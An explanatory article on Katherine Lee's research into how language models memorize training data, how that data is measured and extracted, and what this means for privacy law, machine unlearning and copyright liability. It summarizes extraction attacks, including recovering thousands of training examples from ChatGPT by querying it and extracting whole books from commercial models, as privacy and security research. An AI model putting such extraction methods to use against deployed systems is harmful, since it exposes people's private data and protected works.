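# Katherine Lee on memorization, privacy, copyright and who answers for AI outputs

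## Who Katherine Lee is and what she means by memorization

Katherine Lee is a machine-learning researcher who measures how much generative AI models can reproduce of their training data, the text, images or other material developers use to build them. This can include somebody's phone number or several pages of a novel, so her measurements come up in arguments about privacy and copyright. On her own page, Lee says she worked at Google Brain from 2017 to 2023 and Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and is now a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The speaker biography *Katherine Lee*, from the University of Colorado technology-policy centre Silicon Flatirons, describes her as a PhD candidate at Cornell University.

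She also runs the GenLaw Center, which she co-founded to get computer scientists and lawyers working on the same problems. The center describes its work as research on evaluating AI systems with policy in mind. Lee organized its first workshop, in Honolulu in July 2023, with the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, the law professor James Grimmelmann and others.

Lee argues that privacy leaks and copyright disputes share technical causes, because both can begin with a model reproducing its training data. She holds that legal arguments about either must start from precise definitions of what the model did, and that responsibility for an output depends on choices made by many parties, from the people who assembled the data to the person who typed the prompt. Some of this comes from talks where she spoke for herself, and some from papers with dozens of co-authors, who may not agree with her about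 the rest.

Lee's employer, OpenAI, has a stake in these questions. The New York Times sued it in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training, according to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* reports that by January 2026 OpenAI was a defendant in a federal case in New York that combines 16 copyright suits. GenLaw has also taken industry money, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sponsoring its first workshop. But Lee's main measurement papers predate her move to OpenAI, and one of them exposed a weakness in ChatGPT while she worked for Google, when a suspicious reader would have worried about bias against OpenAI.

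### How a model comes to hold text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its weights, the numbers inside the model, determine those probabilities. During training, a program goes through billions or trillions of tokens of real text, compares the model's probabilities at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more likely. The program has no instruction to copy text, but if a passage occurs thousands of times in the data, thousands of adjustments go in the same direction. Eventually the model, given the opening words, assigns each following word a probability close to 1, and a user who supplies the opening may get the rest.

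Lee explained this to a panel of lawyers in Boulder in October 2023. In the transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *Generative AI and Copyright Conference* (2023), she says that developers train a model to produce the next word of the sequences in its data, not to answer a request for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* with that chapter. The model's probabilities concentrate where there is the most data, she says, and most outputs are not copies. Her frequent co-author Nicholas Carlini was blunter at the GenLaw workshop. He compared training to preparing for the bar exam by memorizing the answers to every past test, with any wider ability coming by luck, according to Grimmelmann's *GenLaw*, a live blog that paraphrases the speakers. Lee's explanation is more useful for what follows because it implies that memorization will be uneven.

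### What counts as memorization

In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) say that a model has memorized when it encodes details of its training data in a way that lets it generate outputs closely resembling that data. They use "memorization" and "regurgitation" interchangeably in the main text, but note in a footnote that some researchers use "memorization" to mean that the model contains a perfect copy and "regurgitation" to mean that it can output its training data.

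Some such separation is worth keeping, even without the demand for perfection, because a model may have memorized a passage that no user ever sees. Regurgitation is the appearance of memorized training data in an output. Extraction means recovering training data from a model by querying it, and researchers mostly measure memorization this way. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs, and points out that nobody can extract what the model has not memorized. Whether a model that has memorized a book is legally a copy of it is a separate question for courts.

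The workshop report lists 35 people from universities, AI companies and advocacy groups, and notes that they do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Even so, Lee and her colleagues now use two of its clarifications in their arguments.

Cooper and colleagues reject the use of "memorized" to describe an image generator that imitates an artist's style, though people outside the field sometimes use the word this way. A picture can resemble a painter's work in general without reproducing any particular painting, and researchers study stylistic similarity with other measures. This distinction is only about vocabulary, and the painter may still have a grievance that memorization figures don't measure.

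The other concerns human memory. People distinguish between deliberately memorizing something, as an actor does with a script, and happening to remember it. That distinction has no counterpart in a model, which has no intention to memorize and is trained on the examples it memorizes in the same way as on all the others. Cooper and colleagues conclude that, for models, memorization is "merely a property assigned to their outputs and weights through technical definitions". If they are right, one has to choose a definition before asking how much a model has memorized.

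Speaking for herself at the GenLaw workshop in 2023, Lee was less definite than the report. By Grimmelmann's paraphrase, she said that it is hard even to define regurgitation or memorization. It is probably fine for a model to output "Please like and subscribe", while another phrase might cause trouble in the wrong context. "Please like and subscribe" certainly appears many times in the training data, so a purely technical test would count it as memorized, and someone would then have to decide whether it matters.

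In Boulder, Lee responded to Andy Gass, a lawyer with clients in the field, who had described memorization as verbatim replication. She said that approximate memorization, "approximately getting it right", is perhaps troubling too. A test for exact matches would miss a chapter with a few words changed.

Gass then asked whether models with smaller training sets memorize more. Lee declined to say, even when he told her to hold everything else constant, because nobody can hold everything else constant. To bring a small model and a large one to the same quality, a developer has to change the data, the length of training and the training process together, and each of these affects memorization. Her answer was correct. She keeps returning to developers' choices because the size of a dataset on its own predicts little.

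### How the definition sets the number

The models studied in Lee's early measurement papers are now outdated, but the papers' definitions of memorization are still in use. Those definitions show how much a reported percentage depends on the rule for what counts as memorized.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) studied repeated text in training data. In C4, a public collection of web pages that developers use for training, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding design more than 60,000 times. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on the original collection, and trained the same kind of model on two versions from which they had removed repeats (deduplication). They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it fell inside a run of 50 tokens that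 also occurs verbatim in the training data.

After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the original model's tokens counted as memorized, against 0.19% and 0.14% for the models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication did not make the models worse overall at predicting text. But the researchers did not separate phone numbers from stock phrases, or from quotations that a user might want word for word, and they thought that much of the memorized text, such as "Please like and subscribe", was fairly harmless.

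A model may reproduce training text when prompted that it would not produce unprompted. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model reproduces when the tester already has the beginning of a passage. They call a string extractable if the model produces it word for word when given the tokens that precede it in the training data. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable. Their tests used the last 50 tokens of each passage as the string to recover.

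They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of four models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and with its public training set, the Pile. One sample of about 50,000 passages was random. Another, much larger, deliberately over-represented repeated passages, because a random draw contains too few of them to reveal a trend. Three trends emerged:

- Larger models memorized more. A tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted.
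- Passages that occurred more often in the data were more likely to come out.
- Longer prompts recovered more. From the largest model, 50 tokens of context extracted 33% of the test passages and 450 tokens extracted 65%.

To test whether bigger models are just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, against 40% for the comparable GPT-Neo model. The control is convincing, but neither figure describes the Pile as a whole, because the sample contained many repeated passages. The researchers estimated that at least 1% of the whole dataset could be extracted from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

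The measured rate also depended on the matching rule. Among passages repeated 100 times, 15.8% of outputs matched the true continuation of the prompt, but 32.6% of the same outputs appeared somewhere in the training data.

The 1% and 65% figures are for a tester who has the training data, which an outsider lacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, with Lee as senior author, therefore distinguished two kinds of memorization in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Discoverable memorization appears when a tester prompts the model with real training text, while extractable memorization is what an adversary can recover without access to that text. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in query fees, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. Ordinary testing had suggested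 that the model memorized almost nothing, because its training as an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team checked ChatGPT's outputs against nine terabytes of public web text and could not count anything memorized from outside that collection. They required a match to run to at least 50 tokens. Apart from direct quotations, news articles written after a large web dataset was complete shared no run longer than 25 tokens with it, and the team doubled that length to be safe. They told OpenAI about the weakness in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

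Other researchers define memorization without requiring a model's output to match its source. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) defines "unintended memorization" as the information a model holds about its particular dataset, after subtracting what it has learned about language in general. By this measure, GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. This estimate of capacity doesn't show whether a model has memorized a given novel, so a copyright plaintiff or a privacy regulator would find Lee's kind of test more useful.

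Even among tests like Lee's, prior estimates of the memorized share of training sequences range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Each estimate is an average for particular models, datasets and procedures.

### From yes or no to a probability

A weakness of the 2022 definition is that it relies on greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the single most probable token, so each prompt produces only one answer. Commercial chatbots usually pick among the probable tokens at random, so the same prompt can give different answers each time.

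*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, gives an example of what this misses. A 12-billion-parameter model called Pythia reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage correctly under greedy decoding. It ranked the true 37th token second, so the output diverged from the passage there and never returned to it. With random sampling, the same model produced the entire 50-token passage 16.2% of the time. The old test would have recorded a failure, although a user could expect to get the passage after about six attempts.

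Their replacement asks how likely the passage is to appear. Call the chance in a single attempt *q*. The tester finds it by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn, which takes one pass through the model and no repeated sampling. If every token of a 50-token passage has a probability of about 91%, for instance, *q* comes to about 1%. The chance of missing the passage in one attempt is 1 − *q*, and the chance of missing it *n* times running is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Hence:

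chance of at least one appearance in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reaching 90% takes 230 attempts. One failed attempt is therefore very weak evidence that such a passage can't be extracted, and a company can lower the risk by limiting how often users repeat a query.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With enough attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If the tester requires a 99.9% chance that a passage appears, the new measure exceeds the greedy rate only after 169 attempts, more than most users would make. Switching measures can reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under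 greedy decoding but a lower one under the new measure.

Given enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by chance, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 attempts, and with a required probability of 90%, the model produced 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the Enron ones. This is a good control, but the unseen emails came from a spam collection, so they were also a different kind of email.

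The paper deliberately sets no threshold for an acceptable risk. A credit card number that appears once in ten thousand attempts may be harmful, even though a generic phrase that appears once in ten may be harmless. A few months earlier, Lee (2024) had made the same distinction on her own in *A Case Study*, slides for a talk on testing AI systems for weaknesses. She wrote that methods and definitions generalize from one case to another but interpretations do not.

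### Measurements in 2026

The newer studies examine whole books and commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two entire in-copyright books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers tested four commercial models, mostly with one run per book, so they treat their figures as a loose lower bound. They also decline to conclude that Claude memorizes more than the other three.

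*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a claim of similar size that has held up less well. It reports tests of 81 books on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after further training on other books, in which the outputs "covered" up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that the coverage figure counts any match of five consecutive words, while the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can turn up by accident, especially when the outputs pooled for one book are about a hundred times its length. The prompts also contained plot summaries, which may have leaked wording from the original.

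Cooper helped develop a competing measure and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection looks sound. It gives reason to distrust the 85–90% figure. Cooper still accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are real extraction.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) offers a way to settle such disputes by measurement. A model cannot have memorized text that was never in its training data, so the probabilities it gives to such text show how well it can predict text without memorizing it. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. So roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorization at that length were false alarms, which supports Cooper's complaint about short matches.

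The same comparison can reveal memorization that no one could extract in practice. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model, a passage can count as memorized at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because unseen text has an even lower probability. At a billion attempts a second, such a passage would take about 30 billion years to appear. The paper therefore uses "extractable memorization" only for passages that are both demonstrably memorized and nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

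By November 2026 researchers were using the probability measure to judge methods for reducing memorization in trained models. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies it to overlapping 100-token windows of four books, including *Animal Farm* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a component that restricts information flow through the model cut the scores substantially on all four books, compared with both the original model and one with an ordinary extra layer. After such a change, a passage may still be far more probable than text the model was not trained on, which would mean that the model has kept the passage and users are only less likely to see it.

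## Why Lee links privacy to copyright, and where the two part

At the Boulder conference in October 2023, a lawyer in the audience asked Lee which human decisions guide a model's training, especially those meant to make it behave ethically. Lee answered that copyright is only one of many issues with generative AI. Copyright, privacy and potential leaks of intellectual property "all have similar technical roots", she said, according to Silicon Flatirons' transcript. She treated them all as part of the engineering task of making a useful model. Such a model sometimes produces copyrighted content, she explained, though there are times when it shouldn't, and keeping private information private is another value a developer may want to build in.

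Privacy and copyright problems both arise from training, which treats a phone number, a news article and a manufacturing formula alike. The process doesn't mark the number as private or the article as somebody's property. In the GenLaw workshop report, Cooper and colleagues apply this to trade secrets. If a company fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset) on its own documents, a hostile user might extract them. The slides for a talk by Lee (2022), *Memorization in Language Models*, show leaks side by side, including copyrighted text, chat logs and working API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

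### Two tweets

A 2022 poster by Lee illustrates "Different harms when memorizing" with two items, a tweet from Joe Biden and your tweet. The poster doesn't explain the difference, but her other work from that year does.

If a model reproduces both tweets word for word, any test for memorization gives them the same score. Biden was president and wrote for everybody, so a chatbot that repeats his tweet to a stranger reveals nothing he wanted to keep private. You may have written yours for a few hundred acquaintances and deleted it a week later. A model trained on it before you deleted it can still reproduce it for people you never meant to reach.

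In her December 2022 slides, Lee makes the same point with two made-up quotations. In one, Donald Trump praises tariffs, and in the other, Sally Smith calls Sam "the worst". The quotations have the same form, so software that looks only at form can't identify which one might hurt somebody. Lee adds that a developer who blocks everything that might be memorized will also block harmless text.

### Why the usual protections fall short

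Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that, to preserve privacy, a model must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is acceptable to share a fact depends on whom it is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms people shared it.

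In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks what she will do about custody of the kids, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Three messages now contain her secret, and Alice wrote only one of them.

One common defence is sanitization, in which a developer removes private details from the text before training. This works for a social security number in the standard format but works badly for an email address written as "first initial last name at gmail dot com", and Bob's question about custody contains no identifier to remove. Deduplication doesn't solve the problem either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before publication, in emails that shared a secret but weren't copies of each other.

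The other defence is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. Let *A* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and *S* any set of models it might produce. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

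The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including your record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. Someone who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether your record was in the data.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever a record contains, which is an advantage over sanitization, but someone has to define a record. If a record is one sentence, the guarantee covers very little of Alice's secret, and even if it is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages are still outside it. The guarantee also weakens as more people share a secret, because for *k* records the exponent becomes *k*ε. With ε at 0.1 and one record for each of 300 journalists, the permitted factor is e^30, or about ten trillion, which is too large to rule anything out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that actual leakage is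 often well below the mathematical limit and that either defence is better for a user than none, but they object to calling the result privacy.

Lee and her coauthors also don't accept that developers may train on text just because it is on the web. People post other people's addresses to harass them. In the Enron emails, which became public after the company's collapse, an employee gives a colleague his wife's social security number, and she had no say in it. Asking users for consent doesn't help much, since one person can't consent for another and even specialists only partly understand the risks. Lee and her coauthors conclude that developers should train on text that people explicitly produced for public use. A developer could then adapt the model to a user's private data, provided that only that user uses the result. Lee endorses this plan in her slides and says that it meaningfully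 preserves privacy.

The criticism of existing methods is stronger than the proposal, though part of the criticism is dated. Lee and her coauthors thought the algorithms of 2022 could not recognize that Bob's question was sensitive, and a current model probably could. But the necessary context is often missing from the text, and neither a person nor a model can tell from Bob's message alone whether Alice minded Charlie knowing. The proposal also has a gap, since a gossip column is written for the public and can still expose its subject. Developers would have to ask whether the writer's intention counts or that of the person written about. Lee and her coauthors admit that separating out text meant for the public is hard.

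### The same rule applied to copyright

A privacy rule that let developers train only on text meant for the public would do almost nothing for copyright owners, because copyright also protects published work. A developer could follow the rule and still train on newspaper articles and every published novel. Using only licensed text wouldn't guarantee privacy either. If the licence covered an archive of emails, the developer could still take in phone numbers, which are often private but can't be copyrighted because they are facts. Some text, such as an unpublished love letter, raises both privacy and copyright problems.

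Evidence from privacy research also doesn't always apply to copyright. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Lee's co-author Carlini (2025) complains that lawyers on both sides misuse their joint work. He looks for phone numbers and faces rather than poems, because an attacker wants private information such as medical histories. He also prompts models in whatever way makes them leak most, and stops once he has shown that a leak is possible. That is enough to warn a hospital against releasing a model trained on patient records, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get protected expression out of a chatbot, and Carlini tells lawyers not to infer a rate from it. Lee is right that the leaks have "similar technical roots," but a lawyer can't use a number from a privacy study in a copyright case without checking what the researchers were looking for.

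### What happens when somebody asks for deletion

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, with some exceptions. US copyright law has a similar-looking procedure called notice and takedown, in which a copyright owner notifies a website and the site removes the file.

A video site can find a file and delete it. Cooper and colleagues devote a section of the GenLaw report to why this doesn't work for models. Training spreads the effect of each example across the weights, so a developer must either find and cancel every trace of it or train the whole model again. The goal is also unclear, because researchers have no settled definition of an example's "impact" or its "removal". Researchers in machine unlearning are trying to define these terms and to find methods that need less computation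 than retraining.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest treatment of the subject by Lee's circle, and she was one of its two project leads. It distinguishes two goals that people confuse. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression means keeping certain content out of outputs, for example with an output filter.

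Removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A developer can remove data reliably by deleting it from the training set and training a new model, which researchers call the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because the new model may still produce what the developer wanted gone. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very like him, since it generalizes from everything else it learned. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, and a new prompt may get around the block.

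Which goal matters depends on the complaint. Someone who fears that strangers will find her address mainly wants suppression, while someone who objects to a company using her data at all wants removal. Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request under Article 17 might have nothing to do with outputs. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the article covers trained models as well as datasets, but lawyers haven't settled this, and requiring a company to scrap a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. Alice's case suggests why, since a company could retrain without anything she wrote and still have Bob's messages about her.

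### One person's deletion, another person's leak

Retraining can also have side effects. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), which Lee co-wrote, tested how adding or deleting some people's data affects other people's. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. They repeated some tests on newer models. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken from random web text. An address counted as extracted if it appeared in an output and was in the training data. The researchers had checked beforehand that the original model didn't produce the addresses.

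The model output some addresses only after it had trained on other people's addresses. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it made up as much as a third of the memorization they saw. Overlapping text usually triggered it, such as another person's matching first name. The researchers found 177 such addresses across all runs. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 stopped appearing.

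Adding data made people already in the dataset more likely to have their addresses extracted. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, with three passes through the data. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all. The added addresses explain only part of this increase, because extraction of addresses that were there from the start also rose, by as much as 7.5 times.

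They then removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned again from the original model and ran the same prompts. New addresses appeared, belonging to people whose data had seemed safe. After four rounds, the prompts produced no more. Retraining always involves some chance variation, so the team also trained five models with nothing removed. In all five comparisons, the models with deletions revealed more new addresses.

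The control makes the effect credible, but its size is uncertain. The deletion test used greedy decoding, so a slight change in probability could expose an address that the model had almost leaked before. This fits the researchers' own explanation that the newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start. Email addresses also share names and domains unusually often, and the team didn't test medical notes, street addresses, or unlearning methods that avoid retraining. Still, the law treats deletion as a matter between one person and one company, while in this test honouring one person's request put somebody else at risk.

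### How regulators treat memorized personal data

EU privacy law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it matters whether a model counts as anonymous. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that national authorities must decide case by case. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, for a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could either identify the people whose data went into it or extract that data from it.

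Lee and her co-authors measure extraction, so their methods suit the second half of the test. They also show how much that half leaves open, since a regulator has to decide how many extraction attempts count. If the ripple effects hold for commercial models, a model that passes the test in March could fail it in June after further training on other people's data. Lee hasn't drawn this conclusion publicly, but it follows from the work she co-wrote.

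The Board has since turned to how developers collect data. In July, it adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026) as a draft for consultation. The guidelines recommend setting precise criteria for what to collect, filtering out certain kinds of data, using synthetic data where possible, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Comments were due by 30 October, according to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026).

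Honoring websites' blocks on scrapers comes closer to the 2022 paper's position than sanitization alone would, since it partly accounts for where text came from and what its publisher wanted. But the website's owner decides whether to block scrapers, so this works much better for a newspaper guarding its own articles than for a person whose address someone else has posted.

Other authorities are moving in the same direction. Britain's Information Commission published expectations for generative-AI developers on 8 October 2026, covering topics including transparency, lawful basis and individual rights. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds them broadly in line with the EDPB's position but different in practical detail, documentation and the handling of especially sensitive data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council, a human-rights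 organization separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that directly address training-data leaks, with adoption planned for November. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, that it has spent recent weeks questioning global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

### The objection that models are not databases

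Stout (2026), writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that much of this rests on a bad analogy between models and databases. He says that a model holds probabilities rather than retrievable records, that it rarely reproduces training text, and that privacy harm arises when an output discloses something. US law, he says, generally attaches liability to disclosure, use or access, not to the mere existence of statistical patterns in the weights. He concludes that rules written for databases would burden a useful technology to prevent marginal harms.

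Lee and her co-authors agree with the premise. Bogen and colleagues say outright that a model is not like a database, and Borkar and colleagues add a footnote denying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. But they conclude that if there is no record to delete, a company can't easily honour a deletion request, and the person who made it is worse off than with a database.

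It is harder to judge how rare memorization is. Stout cites a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers confirmed 604 memorized passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. Carlini, who led the study, rejects that reading. His team checked only about 1,800 outputs by hand and found that roughly 600 were memorized, so the 0.1% figure is right only if none of the unchecked outputs were memorized. A third isn't the true rate either, because the team had picked out suspicious outputs to check.

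Stout also says that models are unlikely to repeat a private person's details unless they appear many times online. The ripple-effects experiment partly counters this, because the model reproduced some addresses that appeared only once in the dataset. But that model was fine-tuned on a small dataset, where each example has more influence than it would among trillions of tokens. Mireshghallah, Lee's co-author on both that study and the 2022 privacy paper, takes a similar view of the risks. In *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization*, Mireshghallah calls word-for-word memorization of the original training data "overrated" and considers fine-tuning data the real danger.

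On the evidence so far, Stout is probably right that a chatbot trained on the open web seldom reveals a private person's details to an ordinary user. He is also right that an invented claim about somebody doesn't prove a leak. His argument is much weaker for a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own files, where all the data is sensitive and a low average rate of leaks doesn't help the patient whose record the model reveals.

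## Who is responsible when a model reproduces a protected work

At the Boulder conference, the moderator asked the lawyer Andy Gass whether AI companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted works. Speaking for himself rather than his clients, Gass said yes, based on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission.

Gass started with what he called the base case, in which a company copies an enormous amount of text to train a model whose outputs don't resemble any particular text. According to Silicon Flatirons' transcript, he compared this with two disputes that the copyright owners lost. In one, a rival copied Sega's operating system to work out how to make compatible video games. In the other, Google scanned whole libraries to make books searchable but showed users only snippets. Gass concluded that copying is fair use if the public never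 sees the copies and the output wouldn't infringe on its own.

Lee replied that this argument assumes the output doesn't infringe, when "a lot of the outputs are duplicates of examples in the training data". It felt circular to her, because the claim that the outputs don't infringe and the claim that the process is transformative were each used to support the other. She then said that most outputs are not copies, and asked Gass to consider three cases: outputs that copy, outputs that don't, and the much harder case of outputs that are similar only in some ways. He had mostly discussed outputs that don't copy.

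Her two statements about frequency are compatible only if "a lot" means a large number rather than a large share. The deduplication study supports the second statement, since verbatim copying made up only a small share of what the models wrote without a prompt. But that share doesn't measure the rate of infringement, because US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and an output can meet that test without matching word for word.

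The charge of circularity is a little harsh, since Gass had said that a request for a chapter of *Harry Potter* raises different issues. But a company copies works for training before anyone knows what users will ask for, and the harmless answers and the infringing ones depend on the same copies. Lee was right that an argument about the harmless answers doesn't settle whether the copying was fair.

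Cynthia Arato, another lawyer on the panel, thought there was no base case. She argued that a model has to take in whole sentences and paragraphs to imitate human writing, so training uses the expression that copyright protects. She said Gass's precedents were different because Sega's code was largely functional and Google's snippets didn't substitute for the books, whereas a chatbot's answer can substitute for a news story. Her best evidence was memorization, because a model that can reproduce a passage has kept its wording. She also said that chatbots' invented facts show that models copy expression rather than learn facts, but this evidence is weaker, because a model could also invent facts if it had learned the real ones badly.

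Oren Bracha took the opposite position to Gass, and a more extreme one. He argued that training copies don't infringe at all, so the question of fair use never arises. He said nobody reads these copies for their expression, and he called objecting to their mere physical existence "copy fetishism". He accepted that an output could infringe, and that some legal doctrine might trace responsibility back to the trainer. He admitted that his view was unconventional. It has the advantage of treating a model's training like a person's reading, but if a model can reproduce an author's text, it does little for the author until somebody prompts the model to do so.

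### One news article, eight stages

Lee told the panel that responsibility depends on how developers build each model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann explain this in detail in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, published in its final journal form in 2025. They divide the generative AI supply chain into eight stages: the creation of expressive works, data creation, dataset collection and curation, pre-training, fine-tuning, release or deployment, generation, and alignment.

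Suppose a reporter at a small newspaper writes an article investigating why a bridge collapsed. The article is an expressive work, and copyright protects its wording but not the facts she found or her theory of the collapse. Anyone may repeat those in other words. She has made no decision about AI, but her article may become training data even if she objects.

At the data-creation stage, the newspaper turns the article into a web page, which doesn't change its copyright status. Then 300 other websites republish it, a few under licence and the rest without asking. The copyright question at this stage is which of these copies are lawful.

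Next, someone collects the pages into a dataset, and it need not be the company that trains the model. The nonprofit LAION curated the image datasets used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The curator decides which sites to scrape, what to filter out and whether to remove repeats. If all 300 reposts stay in, the dataset holds 300 complete copies of the article. Lee and colleagues call complete literal copying the paradigm case of substantial similarity. A curator can infringe without knowing that the article is protected, so she needs a defence, usually fair use. Releasing the dataset under an open licence doesn't help, because she can't license other people's articles.

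In pre-training, a company chooses the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so the trained model may be able to produce the article. One argument is that the model itself is then a copy. Nobody can read the article by looking at the weights, but the law treats a Blu-ray disc as a copy of a film even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the disc. On this argument, a model that can produce the article nearly word for word infringes even if no user ever asks for it.

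Another company might then fine-tune the model on business news. Fine-tuning may reduce what the model memorized in pre-training but doesn't reliably remove it, and the model may also memorize some of the new data. The company may also undo the original developer's safeguards. If the tuned model copies more than before, a court would have to ask whether the new data caused this or the fine-tuning brought out text the model had already memorized.

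At the release or deployment stage, a developer either publishes the model's weights or keeps them behind a service such as a chatbot. Once the weights are published, anyone can download the model, and the developer can't recall the files. If the model counts as a copy of the article, each download may infringe the newspaper's exclusive right to distribute the article. A company that runs a service can add instructions to the user's prompt and block some outputs. That control makes it harder for the company to claim that it merely supplied a tool.

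Generation is the stage the public sees, as when a reader asks the chatbot about the bridge and it outputs six paragraphs of the investigation. US law distinguishes the direct infringer, whose actions most immediately cause the copy, from indirect infringers, who contribute to it or profit from it. If the reader pasted in the opening and asked for the rest, the reader may be the direct infringer, and the company resembles a shop with a self-service photocopier. If the reader only asked why the bridge fell, the company may be the direct infringer, like a bookshop that sold a pirated edition to an unsuspecting customer. The reader and the company may both be direct infringers if the company built the service to reproduce news stories and the reader wanted one.

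The chatbot may also have fetched the article from the web while composing its answer, a technique called retrieval. In that case the model need not have memorized the article. A newspaper that wants to prove memorization therefore has to rule out retrieval first.

In alignment, the developer adjusts the model using users' or paid workers' ratings of its outputs. If raters mark down long quotations from the news, the chatbot will usually summarize instead, though the article might still be in the weights. The company's liability depends on what it knew and could have prevented. As Lee and colleagues read the case law, a company isn't liable for contributing to infringement just because it knows that some users will get copied text. But once the newspaper complains specifically about the bridge investigation, the company has to try to stop the chatbot from reproducing it again.

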